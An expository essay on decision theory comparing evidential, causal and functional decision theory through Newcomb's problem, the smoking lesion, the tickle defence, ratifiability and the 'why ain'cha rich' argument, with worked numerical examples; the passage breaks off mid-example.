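The second requirement gives an exact threshold for Newcomb's problem. Let M be the uncertain prize, s the sure prize and r the ratio s/M. If the predictor is right with probability p whichever way the agent chooses, one-boxing is worth p × M to an EDT agent, and two-boxing is worth (1 − p) × M + s. One-boxing is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × M + s

Dividing by M and collecting terms gives 2p − 1 > r, or

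p > (1 + r)/2

For the usual sums r is 0.001, which gives the 50.05 percent that Gardner's correspondents worked out. The threshold rises as the sure prize approaches the uncertain one:

| Sure prize (uncertain prize $1,000,000) | r | EDT takes one box if accuracy exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.001 | 50.05% |
| $100,000 | 0.1 | 55% |
| $500,000 | 0.5 | 75% |
| $900,000 | 0.9 | 95% |
| $1,000,000 | 1 | No accuracy is enough |

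In the last row, even a perfect predictor only makes the two acts equally good. Nozick's figure of $980,000 for a 99 percent accurate predictor fits the same formula.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) gives the general formula, which covers predictors that may be better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other. The formula uses the average of the credence that the predictor is right given that the agent one-boxes and the credence that it is right given that the agent two-boxes. This average can differ from the predictor's overall success rate. If 95 percent of people take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing is right 95 percent of the time. But it is right about every two-boxer and no one-boxer, so the average is 50 percent, and an EDT agent facing it takes both boxes.

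The usual accuracy threshold is so low that the case doesn't need a nearly infallible predictor. *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow's review of a collection of essays, uses one that is right 60 percent of the time. An "evil genius" has given the agent a sealed cheque and now asks for £1,000. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if she predicted that the agent would pay and for £1,000 if she predicted a refusal. EDT gives paying an expected value of £599,400 and refusing one of £400,600, so it favours paying by almost £200,000.

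Lewis argues that the predictor can be another person in the same position. Two prisoners are each offered $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other turns the $1,000 down. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by taking the $1,000 whatever the other does, but both do better if both turn it down. Each prisoner's choice is some evidence about the other's if they think at all alike. Lewis adds that both theories recommend taking the $1,000 if the prisoners are too different, if both are prone to choose at random, or if r, the value of the $1,000 relative to the $1,000,000, is too high.

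CDT recommends taking both boxes however accurate the predictor is. Greater accuracy only strengthens the evidence that the act gives about what is in the boxes, and CDT doesn't count that evidence as a reason to take one box. Some people who would take both boxes from a fallible predictor think that one-boxing is plainly right if the predictor cannot err, since the choice is then between a certain million and a certain thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this, citing the philosopher Howard Sobel, because even a one-boxer who was certain to get the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

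### When FDT departs from CDT

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that FDT can differ from CDT only when something besides the agent's act depends on the agent's decision procedure. Usually this is a predictor that models the procedure or another agent that runs it.

FDT, too, departs from causal decision theory only when the dependence makes a large enough difference to expected utility. The same comparison of shifts applies, with P(K | a) replaced by the probability of K on the supposition that the procedure returns a. In the standard Newcomb's problem, this gives the same threshold of (1 + r)/2 if all the predictor's accuracy comes from modelling the procedure. Accuracy that comes from the agent's eye colour, for example, counts for EDT but not for FDT.

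When a prediction affects what the agent sees, FDT compares whole policies. With transparent boxes, a policy of taking one box on seeing the million, and both boxes otherwise, is worth p × M + (1 − p) × s. A policy of always taking both is worth (1 − p) × M + s. The first is better when p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 50.025 percent for the usual sums. This threshold is slightly lower than before because the agent gives up the $1,000 only when the million is there. EDT and CDT agree in this case, so FDT can depart from CDT where EDT does not.

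The reverse happens in the cosmic ray problem, from Yudkowsky and Soares. An agent may take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike it and make it take the other amount, in which case it will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then most likely mean that a cosmic ray had struck it. EDT therefore values taking the $100 at about −$900 and taking the $1 at about $1, so the agent takes the $1, as it expected to.

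The causal disadvantage of taking the $1 is $99, and the evidential shift against the $100 is close to $1,000, so the condition for disagreement holds. But the ray does not depend on the output of the agent's procedure, so CDT and FDT each treat a strike as equally likely whichever act the agent takes, and both recommend the $100.

This counts against EDT only if the agent can reasonably start with such a belief about itself. For the shift to exceed $99, taking the $100 must raise the probability of a strike by about 10 percentage points. That happens only if the agent thinks that choosing the $100 of its own accord is less than about nine times as likely as being hit by a ray. An EDT agent that expected to take the $100 would treat taking the $1 as the sign of a strike, and would take the $100. So EDT allows the bad choice but doesn't require it of every agent. Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint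 still has some force, because an agent that starts with the pessimistic belief will behave in a way that confirms it.

### Committing before the prediction

Suppose the agent learns about the boxes before the predictor has studied it, and can bind itself to take only one. CDT recommends doing so, because the commitment will cause the predictor to forecast one-boxing. With 99 percent accuracy, this raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so a CDT agent would pay up to $979,000 to make the commitment. Once the predictor has made its forecast, CDT values the same commitment at −$1,000, because its only effect is to stop the agent from taking the clear box.

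Gallow's general point is that CDT evaluates a future option as EDT does. The agent treats its later choice as one of the effects of what it does now, and uses ordinary correlations to estimate what will accompany that choice. It ignores those correlations only when the choice becomes its present act.

The order of events matters only because it usually determines which events can affect which others. Lewis notes that the predictive process could happen during or after the choice without changing the problem, as long as the choice doesn't affect its result.

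Commitments also help to separate different kinds of correlation. A CDT agent would commit to one-boxing, because the commitment would affect the prediction. If it thought that a lesion caused both smoking and cancer, it would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that would not change the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the two cases must differ in a way that matters to the decision. A causal decision theorist can accept that the commitments differ, since they have different effects, but deny that the later acts differ.

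On this view, the agent was right to commit itself, but one-boxing is still not the rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that a rational person might cultivate a disposition to one-box, and would then freely perform an irrational act. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, avoids calling anyone's choice irrational, because an agent that has truly bound itself makes no decision in front of the boxes and only carries out its earlier plan.

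The case for such a commitment is less clear when there is no sign that Newcomb's problem is coming. Schwarz imagines a second game, Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would two-box in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new game. If the demon judges correctly, people disposed to one-box in the original get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. The one-boxing disposition therefore costs about as much in this game as it earns in the original, so it is worth having only if the original is more likely.

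The second game is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because its payoff depends on behaviour in a different problem. That may be a reason not to judge FDT by it, but someone deciding which disposition to acquire still has to consider every game they might face. A commenter on Schwarz's post gives a better reply, which is that people often reward those they predict will be trustworthy and seldom reward those they predict will be untrustworthy. This is a claim about how common the two kinds of situation are, and it gives a CDT agent a reason to acquire the disposition too.

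### Agents that rewrite themselves

An artificial agent that could rewrite its own code could commit itself without outside help. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if such an agent started out following CDT and noticed that it did badly in Newcomb's problem, it would only partly replace CDT with an acausal theory.

They imagine a CDT agent that is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The agent has two opportunities to rewrite itself:

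1. At time 1, the agent may change its decision procedure.
2. At time 2, someone copies it.
3. At time 3, the agent and its copy may each change their procedures.
4. At time 4, they play.

At time 1, CDT recommends rewriting the procedure so that it cooperates. The copy will inherit the change, so the rewrite causes both players to cooperate and raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2. At time 3, CDT recommends against the same rewrite, because the copy is already separate and becoming a cooperator would lower the agent's payoff by 1 whatever the copy does. The agent has the same preferences at both times, and the recommendation changes only because the rewrite can no longer affect the copy.

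In general, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself will adopt whichever decision procedure has the best effects from then on. The new procedure does well in Newcomb-like problems where the prediction or copying happens after the rewrite, because the rewrite can influence it. The procedure ignores correlations that formed earlier. If a predictor scanned the agent only once, a week before the rewrite, the rewritten agent still takes both boxes.

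Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail problem shows how this could cost an agent money. A researcher has the agent's original source code and can release a virus that would cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay, and predicts this by working out what the original code would do, including whether it would rewrite itself. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides.

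If the original code led the agent to make itself refuse, the researcher would foresee this and leave the agent alone. But rewriting itself now does not change what the researcher infers from the original code. As the CDT agent sees it, becoming a refuser would only turn a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million. If it is sure that the researcher expects payment, it would pay $49 million to avoid the change. An earlier chance to rewrite itself would not help, because the original code was fixed before the agent could act. The same problem arises with a predictor who reads an agent's DNA at birth.

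Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the designers of such a system cannot rely on it to correct its own decision theory, and they say EDT has a similar problem. Their argument shows that repeated self-improvement would not turn CDT into FDT. But it gives a committed causal decision theorist less reason to change their mind, because the rewritten agent ignores old correlations for the same reason that CDT recommends two-boxing.

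### Ordinary decisions

In most decisions, acausal and causal reasoning recommend the same act. Joyce (2009) explains in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* that acts typically indicate outcomes only to the extent that they help to cause or prevent them. Someone who takes an earlier train has evidence that they will arrive on time, but only because the earlier train gets them there sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares show that EDT, CDT and FDT assign the same values whenever the act causes all its correlations with other things, apart from its link to the procedure that produced it.

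The theories can also agree when part of the correlation between an act and an outcome is not causal. Suppose that studying raises a student's chance of passing an exam by 30 percentage points, but that students who study pass 50 points more often than those who don't, because conscientious people both study more and pay more attention in class. If the student cannot tell how conscientious they are, EDT counts all 50 points and CDT only 30. CDT recommends studying if the disutility of the effort is less than 30 percent of the value of passing, and EDT if it is less than 50 percent. They disagree only when the disutility lies between those figures. FDT agrees with CDT here, provided that the student's attention in class did not depend on the decision procedure they are using now.

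Philosophers disagree about how often the two kinds of reasoning recommend different acts in real decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers realistic Newcomb problems plentiful and cites medical cases in which an illness and an attractive behaviour have a common cause but neither causes the other. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects most of the proposed examples and accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma, according to Schwarz's summary of his book. José Luis Bermúdez, whose essay Gallow reviews, holds that in realistic cases people can learn enough before choosing that their act gives them no further evidence, so EDT and CDT agree. Lewis thought the two theories often conflict, because prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life" and each player's choice need only predict the other's slightly better than chance.

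## Perfect copies, the smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Clifton's first reason for looking beyond CDT is that acausal theories seem to give the right answers in particular cases. Newcomb's problem supports this only weakly because people disagree so much about it, so both sides have looked for clearer cases. The best case for the acausal side is a game against an exact copy of oneself. The best-known case against EDT is about a smoker whose habit is a sign of cancer but doesn't cause it.

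### Playing against an exact copy

Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, describes a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of it, move the copy far away and give both systems exactly the same inputs. Each can either send $1,000,000 to the other (cooperate) or take $1,000 for itself (defect). The agent's payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
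|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Lewis's prisoner's dilemma, and CDT again recommends defecting. The agent cannot affect the copy's choice, since the two are so far apart that light from one could not reach the other in time.

But two copies of a deterministic program with the same inputs give the same output, unless one of them malfunctions. If the agent writes a sentence on its whiteboard, its copy writes the same sentence. If someone offered the agent $10 million to write something different from its copy, it would fail however hard it tried. The two outcomes in the table where their choices differ therefore cannot happen. The agent gets $1,000,000 if it cooperates and $1,000 if it defects, and Carlsmith finds the choice extremely easy. EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating.

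This case has no predictor, so two-boxers cannot reply, as they often do to Newcomb's problem, that the predictor rewards irrational people. The argument for cooperating is as good after the copying as before, so it does not depend on what the agent should have committed itself to in advance. Being unsure which of the two systems it is does not give the CDT agent a reason to cooperate, because it gains $1,000 by defecting whichever one it is. That kind of uncertainty can lead it to one-box when a predictor simulates it.

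Carlsmith also objects to the numbers CDT uses. Suppose the agent is 99 percent confident that its copy will defect. Under CDT, defecting is then worth $11,000 and cooperating is worth $10,000. But an agent that cooperates should expect $1,000,000, so it seems odd for the agent to decide by comparing figures it does not believe.

A causal decision theorist can answer that CDT holds the copy's choice fixed to measure what each act would add, so the $10,000 was not meant as a forecast. The theorist can accept that cooperators end up richer and still hold that an agent that cooperates and receives the million would have had $1,001,000 if it had defected.

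This answer depends on what "would have" means. Terence Horgan defended one-boxing in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981) by reading such statements in a "backtracking" way. On this reading, if the agent had acted differently, whatever led to its act would have been different too, and so would the prediction. Likewise, if the agent had defected, its copy would have defected too. The causal theorist prefers the other reading because it reflects what the agent can cause. That preference is natural in most cases, but here it requires the agent to imagine two identical programs responding differently to identical inputs.

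The argument that some outcomes are impossible applies only to exact copies. If the copying introduces small errors, or one system wears a blue hat and the other a red one, all four outcomes are possible. Carlsmith thinks the agent should still take account of the correlation. However, someone could cooperate with an exact copy because a mismatch is impossible, and still take both boxes from a fallible predictor. Carlsmith favours one-boxing but is more tempted to take both boxes when the predictor is a long-dead great-grandfather who was right 80 percent of the time and left the boxes in the attic.

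### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, a gene causes both cancer and smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. (Some versions use a lesion instead of a gene.) The agent would enjoy smoking but would much rather avoid cancer, and does not know whether they have the gene. Nearly everyone thinks the agent should smoke, since abstaining would not protect them from cancer.

Some invented numbers show why EDT seems to disagree. Suppose the agent knows of 600 people who are like them in every relevant way:

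- 300 of them smoke, and 150 of these have the gene.
- 300 do not smoke, and 30 of these have the gene.

People with the gene have a 60 percent chance of cancer and people without it a 10 percent chance, whether or not they smoke. The agent values the pleasure of smoking at 1 and cancer at −100.

An EDT agent estimates that if it smokes, it has a 50 percent chance of having the gene, and so a 35 percent chance of cancer. If it abstains, it estimates a 10 percent chance of having the gene and a 15 percent chance of cancer. CDT uses the overall chance of having the gene, which is 180 in 600, or 30 percent. This gives a 25 percent chance of cancer whether the agent smokes or abstains.

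| | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 1 − 35 = −34 | −15 | Abstain |
| CDT | 1 − 25 = −24 | −25 | Smoke |

The evidence favours abstaining by 20 and abstaining causes a loss of only 1, so EDT prefers it by 19. The agent gives up a pleasure for good news about a gene they already either have or lack. David Lewis called this sort of behaviour "managing the news".

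### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT reply that the agent usually has other evidence about the gene, which makes the evidence from smoking redundant. Their argument has two premises:

1. The gene leads people to smoke only by giving them a desire to smoke.
2. The agent can tell whether they have this desire.

If both are true, the desire screens off smoking from the gene. Once the agent knows whether they have the desire, smoking gives them no further evidence about the gene, so EDT recommends smoking.

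The same 600 people can illustrate this. Suppose that half of them have a craving for cigarettes, and that only people with the craving ever have the gene:

| | Smoke | Do not smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Craving | 250 people, 150 with the gene | 50 people, 30 with the gene |
| No craving | 50 people, none with the gene | 250 people, none with the gene |

Among people with the craving, 60 percent of both smokers and non-smokers have the gene. An agent who notices a craving therefore has a 40 percent chance of cancer whether or not they smoke, and EDT values smoking at −39 and abstaining at −40. An agent who notices no craving has a 10 percent chance of cancer, and the values are −9 and −10. The craving is evidence of the gene, but smoking adds no further evidence, so EDT now recommends smoking in both cases, by the same margin as CDT.

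The defence takes its name from a version of Newcomb's problem, which Khan (2023) retells in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. The agent feels a tickle in their left little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once they have checked for the tickle, they learn nothing more about the box from their choice. Real agents seldom have such a signal, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent always has a substitute, the "metatickle", which is a proposition T that fully describes the agent's beliefs and desires.

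Eells assumed that a common cause such as the gene, G, makes a rational person perform an act, A, only by giving them beliefs and desires in light of which the act is best. If so, someone who already knows T learns nothing more about whether the agent will do A from finding out whether they have the gene:

P(A | T & G) = P(A | T & not-G)

Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so the act also gives no further evidence about the gene:

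P(G | T & A) = P(G | T)

Since smoking is connected with cancer only through the gene, it gives no further evidence about cancer either.

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed also relies on the defence to argue that the realistic medical cases are not counterexamples to EDT, because EDT and CDT give the same advice in them.

### Causes that bypass desire

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a version of the case in which the gene also affects whether an intention to smoke leads to actual smoking. Even an agent who knew all their desires would then get evidence about the gene from finding themselves smoking. Ahmed replies that such an agent really chooses whether to try to smoke, rather than whether to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing Ahmed's argument in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, agrees. The same reply would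 help EDT with the cosmic ray problem, if the ray interferes only after the agent has decided which sum to take.

A gene that affects how people reason is harder for the tickle defence to handle. Suppose that carriers tend to become causal decision theorists and people without the gene tend to become evidential ones. An agent could know all their own beliefs and desires and still get evidence about the gene from how they use them to decide. Eells set this possibility aside because he thought training and other influences on a person's rationality would overwhelm the effect of the common cause. That is plausible for a gene that causes cravings, but someone can stipulate a gene that works differently.

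Such an agent might learn about the gene by noticing how they reason as well as what they want. If they cannot, EDT recommends abstaining. This advice is less obviously wrong than in the original case, because the gene now works much like the predisposition that Newcomb's predictor detects. Causal theorists still think that the agent should smoke, but they can no longer assume that nearly everyone agrees.

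### Knowing one's own desires

Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if rationality includes complete self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something other than their beliefs and desires may influence them, or they may be unable to tell how strong their desires are.

Approximate self-knowledge may not be enough. In the example above, having the gene raises the chance of cancer by 50 percentage points, so a 2-point increase in the probability of the gene is as bad for the agent as smoking is good. Smokers are initially 40 points more likely than non-smokers to have the gene, and the agent's knowledge of their desires has to reduce that difference to less than 2 points before EDT recommends smoking. The worse cancer is compared with missing a cigarette, the more complete the agent's self-knowledge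 has to be.

Ahmed suggests that people need to know their beliefs and desires to apply decision theory at all. Schwarz considers this a confusion, because decision theory requires an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility given their actual beliefs and desires, and someone could do this reliably without knowing what they are. Huttegger (2023) sides with Ahmed in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, arguing that an agent cannot be guided by a theory without access to the quantities it uses, though this access need not be conscious. The disagreement is partly about whether EDT is a guide that people follow or a standard for judging what they do.

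Perhaps an agent who begins without this knowledge can acquire it by deliberating. Ahmed proposes that deciding to smoke would make the agent confident that they will smoke, which would reveal the desire. Schwarz replies that this comes too late, because smoking would be bad news while the agent is undecided, and by the time they are certain enough that it is no longer news, they have already made up their mind.

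Another of Ahmed's arguments requires the agent to have less self-knowledge. Suppose the agent knows that smoking would be bad news, and knows that if they abstain, it will be for this reason. They would then learn only one thing from abstaining, which is that they respond to bad news in the way EDT recommends. That is not evidence about whether they have the gene, so smoking would not be bad news, contrary to the supposition.

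Schwarz answers with a case called Smoking Lesion 2, in which the gene causes a desire so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. The agent lacks the gene but does not know it. They believe everyone with the gene ends up smoking, so abstaining would be excellent evidence that they do not have it. They would actually enjoy smoking only slightly, so EDT recommends abstaining and CDT recommends smoking. Ahmed's argument does not apply, because the agent does not know how much they want to smoke and so does not know whether smoking would be bad news.

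Schwarz is not entirely sure that the case is coherent. It is unusual, because a desire that outweighs the fear of cancer should be easy to notice, and so should its absence. But if EDT is supposed to be correct for every possible agent, one coherent case would refute it.

### Whether EDT must also take both boxes

If the tickle defence works for the gene, it might work for Newcomb's predictor too. Something in the agent's mind must have allowed the predictor to forecast the choice. If it influences the choice through the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent knows them, then one-boxing is no evidence that the opaque box is full. EDT would then recommend taking both boxes. Eells welcomed this result because he wanted EDT to agree with CDT.

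Ahmed accepts the tickle defence in the medical cases but still thinks EDT and CDT conflict in some prisoner's dilemmas. Two players may be alike in how they reason or carry out their decisions, as well as in what they want. Because of such similarities, a player's choice can still be evidence of what the other will do, even when the player already knows their own desires.

An exact copy is an especially clear case, because self-knowledge cannot weaken the correlation between its choice and the agent's. The agent already knows that the copy has the same beliefs and desires, but until it finishes deliberating, it doesn't know whether they will cooperate or defect. The copy is certain to make the same choice as the agent. The agent could only learn through self-knowledge which choice both will make, and it would then have nothing left to decide.

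An evidential decision theorist can therefore smoke and still cooperate with a copy, which many people would consider the right pair of answers. FDT gives both answers without the tickle defence, because the copy's choice depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure and the gene does not. EDT gives these answers only if the agent knows enough about their own desires, whereas FDT needs an account of which things depend on the same procedure.

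### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey tried to bring EDT closer to CDT by adding a requirement called ratifiability. His idea was that people should choose for the person they expect to be once they have chosen. An act is ratifiable if CDT still rates it best once the agent is sure of performing it. In symbols, a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

Σ_K P(K | a) · u(a, K) ≥ Σ_K P(K | a) · u(b, K)

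Both sides use the agent's credences given a. The left side is the value EDT assigns to a, and the right side is the value the agent would expect from switching to b at the last moment.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99 percent accurate predictor, someone sure of one-boxing expects $990,000 but would expect $991,000 from taking both boxes, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because someone sure of two-boxing expects $11,000 and would expect only $10,000 from switching. In the smoking lesion problem, only smoking is ratifiable. An agent sure of smoking would lower its expected utility from −34 to −35 by abstaining, while an agent sure of abstaining would raise it from −15 to −14 by smoking.

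If EDT is restricted to recommending ratifiable acts, it agrees with CDT in these cases. It then also recommends defecting against an exact copy, because an agent that was sure both would cooperate would expect to gain another $1,000 by switching. But this calculation compares cooperating with an outcome in which the agent defects and its copy cooperates, which Carlsmith says cannot happen.

Some problems have no ratifiable act. In the version of Death in Damascus that Khan uses, a woman can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death, who is a reliable predictor, goes to the city where he predicts she will be and kills her if he is right. Survival is worth 10 to her and fleeing costs 1. Whichever city she becomes sure she will be in, Death is probably going there too, so she would do better to choose the other. EDT without the new requirement tells her to stay, because Death will probably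 find her in either city and staying is free.

### Deliberation that changes the evidence

Neither Jeffrey nor Eells explained in detail how deliberation gives an agent the necessary self-knowledge. Huttegger begins with a model by Brian Skyrms in which the agent has a credence about which act it will choose. In Newcomb's problem, this credence moves towards whichever act currently has the higher expected value under EDT. If one-boxing remains strong evidence for the million throughout deliberation, the agent takes one box.

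Skyrms represented Eells's idea by assuming that this evidence weakens as the agent becomes more certain of either act. An undecided agent leans towards one-boxing. As it becomes more confident that it will one-box, its choice becomes weaker evidence about the box's contents, until the two acts have equal value and deliberation stops. In Skyrms's words, the agent is then nearly sure of one-boxing "but never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". It becomes certain of two-boxing only if it was already close to certain of it at the start. This kind of deliberation therefore does not reliably lead to the choice CDT recommends.

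Huttegger changes one assumption, so that the evidence keeps weakening for as long as the agent deliberates, even when the acts have equal value. An agent might move towards one-boxing at first, but it eventually becomes certain that it will take both boxes. Huttegger argues that an agent has no reason to stop thinking just because two acts seem equally good, if it might learn more about its own inclinations by thinking further. He also points out that the stopping point in Skyrms's model is fragile, since a slight further weakening of the evidence would move the agent towards two-boxing.

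With the usual sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT prefers one-boxing as long as the million is over 0.1 percentage points more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing. If the agent starts out thinking that the predictor is 99 percent accurate, the difference is 98 points, and deliberation has to remove almost all of it before EDT prefers two-boxing.

According to Huttegger, this happens only if the agent has access to its own credences and utilities, and deliberation uncovers nearly all the evidence that its act would provide. He says that an agent acts with "integrity" if its choice depends only on its credences, its utilities and a decision rule that it endorses. An agent may reasonably doubt that it has integrity, for example because it thinks that the predictor knows more than it does about how it decides. It may then go on one-boxing. The usual story allows such a predictor, so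 Huttegger's result covers only some of the agents who might face the boxes. The result also does not cover a game against an exact copy, where the agent could treat the two choices as independent only if it stopped believing that the other player is a copy.

Khan found a further limit by applying the same model to Death in Damascus. Some causal decision theorists think the woman's deliberation should settle on fleeing with a probability slightly below one half. Evidential deliberation does not reliably end there, and where it ends depends on exactly how the correlation between her choice and Death's fades. Khan proves that such details make no difference in Newcomb's problem. Making the theories agree in both problems would require added assumptions that Khan considers questionable.

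Abram Demski has proposed another condition under which EDT and CDT agree. Suppose an agent knows its own policy except for a small random element, which keeps every act possible. If it plays against a copy whose random element is independent of its own, it already knows the copy's policy, and its own act is no evidence about the copy's random element. EDT then recommends defecting, as CDT does. It also recommends two-boxing if the predictor cannot foresee the random element. But if the predictor can foresee it, or the copy shares it, the act is still evidence and the theories still disagree.

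Demski suggests removing this remaining disagreement by changing CDT. The agent should treat anything that still helps predict its act, after it takes its own policy into account, as an effect of that act. CDT would then recommend one-boxing against a perfect predictor. It would still recommend smoking, because once an agent knows its policy, knowing whether it has the gene doesn't help it predict what it will do. Demski describes the proposal as far from watertight, and it would require causal theorists to count an earlier prediction as an effect of a later choice.

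CDT can also turn into EDT by accident. The philosopher Andy Egan imagined that Mary wants to shoot her rival, Alfred, but only if she will hit him. She may have a lesion that causes both murderous tendencies and bad aim. She trusts her aim now because she doesn't expect to shoot, but shooting would give her reason to think she has the lesion. Egan concluded that she should evaluate shooting using the causal beliefs she would have after learning that she had shot.

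Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, shows that on standard assumptions this simply gives EDT. If an agent actually does a, then "if I were to do a, S would happen" is true exactly when S happens. It follows that

P(a □→ S | a) = P(S | a)

The left side is Egan's probability and the right side is EDT's. Gibbard and Harper had already proved this result, and Fusco extends it to a version of CDT that Lewis based on objective chances. Ratifiability avoids the problem because it uses the credences given a single act to evaluate all the alternatives. Egan's rule instead evaluates each act with the credences given that act, as EDT does.

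### When it is best to do nothing

The tickle defence helps EDT to imitate CDT by taking account of facts that explain a misleading correlation. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that this strategy cannot work in some ordinary cases that have no misleading correlation to explain. Imagine that someone has a computer that usually works but sometimes freezes. They know nothing about computers, so two things seem true:

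- Leaving the computer alone will not change the probability that it works.
- Tinkering with it will lower that probability.

It follows that they should leave it alone. But an EDT agent cannot normally accept both claims, because its overall credence that the computer will work is a weighted average of its credences given each act. Suppose the computer has a 2/3 chance of working all week if the owner leaves it alone and a 1/3 chance if they tinker with it. If they are 10 percent likely to tinker, their overall credence is about 0.63. Leaving the computer alone raises this to about 0.67, contrary to the first claim.

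Vassend proves a general version for any number of acts. The proof assumes only that some assignment of credences to an agent's own acts would fit with the agent's other beliefs, not that the agent actually has such credences. That assignment must give tinkering a probability above zero. If the agent is certain to leave the computer alone, both claims can be true. CDT avoids this difficulty because it can compare the computer's normal behaviour with what would happen if someone intervened.

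EDT still recommends the right act here, since 2/3 is more than 1/3. Vassend objects that people often lack such figures and reason directly from the two claims, which EDT does not let them do. A reviewer suggested that an EDT agent could replace the first claim with the claim that leaving the computer alone makes it more likely to work. Vassend accepts that this gives the right advice, but argues that the agent could no longer set its overall credence by how often the computer has worked in the past. Its beliefs about the computer would instead depend on its beliefs about what it is going to do.

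That seems a minor drawback. If nobody tinkered with the computer in the past, its record is evidence of how it will behave if nobody tinkers with it now. An EDT agent can use that record to set its credence conditional on leaving the computer alone, and it doesn't need the record for anything else in this decision.

Vassend also considers whether an EDT agent could use causal knowledge to work out its conditional probabilities. The agent could first estimate how the computer behaves undisturbed, then build a second set of credences that includes the effects of its own acts. This would solve the problem, but if EDT agents may use causal reasoning without limit, they can reach the same answers as CDT in every case. In the smoking lesion, they could set the probability of cancer given smoking equal to the probability that CDT uses, and nobody would need the tickle defence. Defenders of EDT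 therefore have to explain which ways of forming conditional probabilities they allow. Eells and Ahmed have a principled answer for the smoker, who relies on evidence about their own desires, but that answer is limited by the smoker's self-knowledge.

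## Arguments that causal decision theorists lose money

Clifton's third reason for looking beyond CDT is that others can exploit an agent that follows it. This idea grew out of an older complaint that people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem end up poorer than people who take one, though a two-boxer who gets $1,000 has still gained money. In newer cases, CDT agents accept trades in which they pay more than they get back, even though they could have declined.

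### "Why ain'cha rich?"

According to Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), one-boxers sometimes taunted two-boxers by asking why, if they were so smart, they weren't rich. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, call this the best-known argument for EDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, restates their version of it in four steps:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxers win more on average than two-boxers.
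2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore does foreseeably better.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone who faces the problem to the option that does foreseeably worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that the rational choice is the one that everyone knows will do better on average, whatever CDT recommends.

Causal decision theorists accept the first three steps but explain the difference in winnings another way. Lewis replies that "the riches were reserved for the irrational", and that two-boxers never had a choice about the million because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose.

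Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports this reply with a case called Bluecomb. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and gets $1,000. Blue is far richer only because of eye colour, and forgoes $1,000 every month by leaving the second box. Wells thinks that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are like Blue, in that the predictor rewards some property of their brains and they get rich despite their choices.

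An evidentialist can answer that Blue already knows their own eye colour, so the choice gives Blue no evidence about the box, and EDT also recommends taking both. In Newcomb's problem, the agent does not yet know which kind of person the predictor took them for. The two sides already disagreed about whether that difference matters, so Bluecomb explains the causal reply but gives a one-boxer little reason to accept it.

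Lewis called the dispute a standoff. He had hoped to show that anyone, whatever their theory, could face a predictor who rewards irrational people, so he imagined one who leaves the million only for those who will make the choice that EDT considers irrational. Such a predictor is impossible because once an EDT agent learns that a choice goes with a million dollars, EDT recommends that choice. A CDT agent can foresee that people who choose rationally by CDT's standard will end up poor, but an EDT agent facing a single choice can never foresee the same about people who follow EDT.

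### Problems in which EDT agents end up poorer

A series of choices can produce what a single choice cannot. Frank Arntzenius proposed an early example, but Ahmed and Price object that it is subtly incoherent and that it averages the winnings over the wrong set of acts. Wells offers another, called Newcomb Coin Toss. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor forecasts which the agent will do and then sets a light:

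- If the box holds the cheque and the forecast is "take it for free", the light is on.
- If the box holds the bill and the forecast is "pay", the light is off.
- Otherwise the predictor tosses another coin to set the light.

The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

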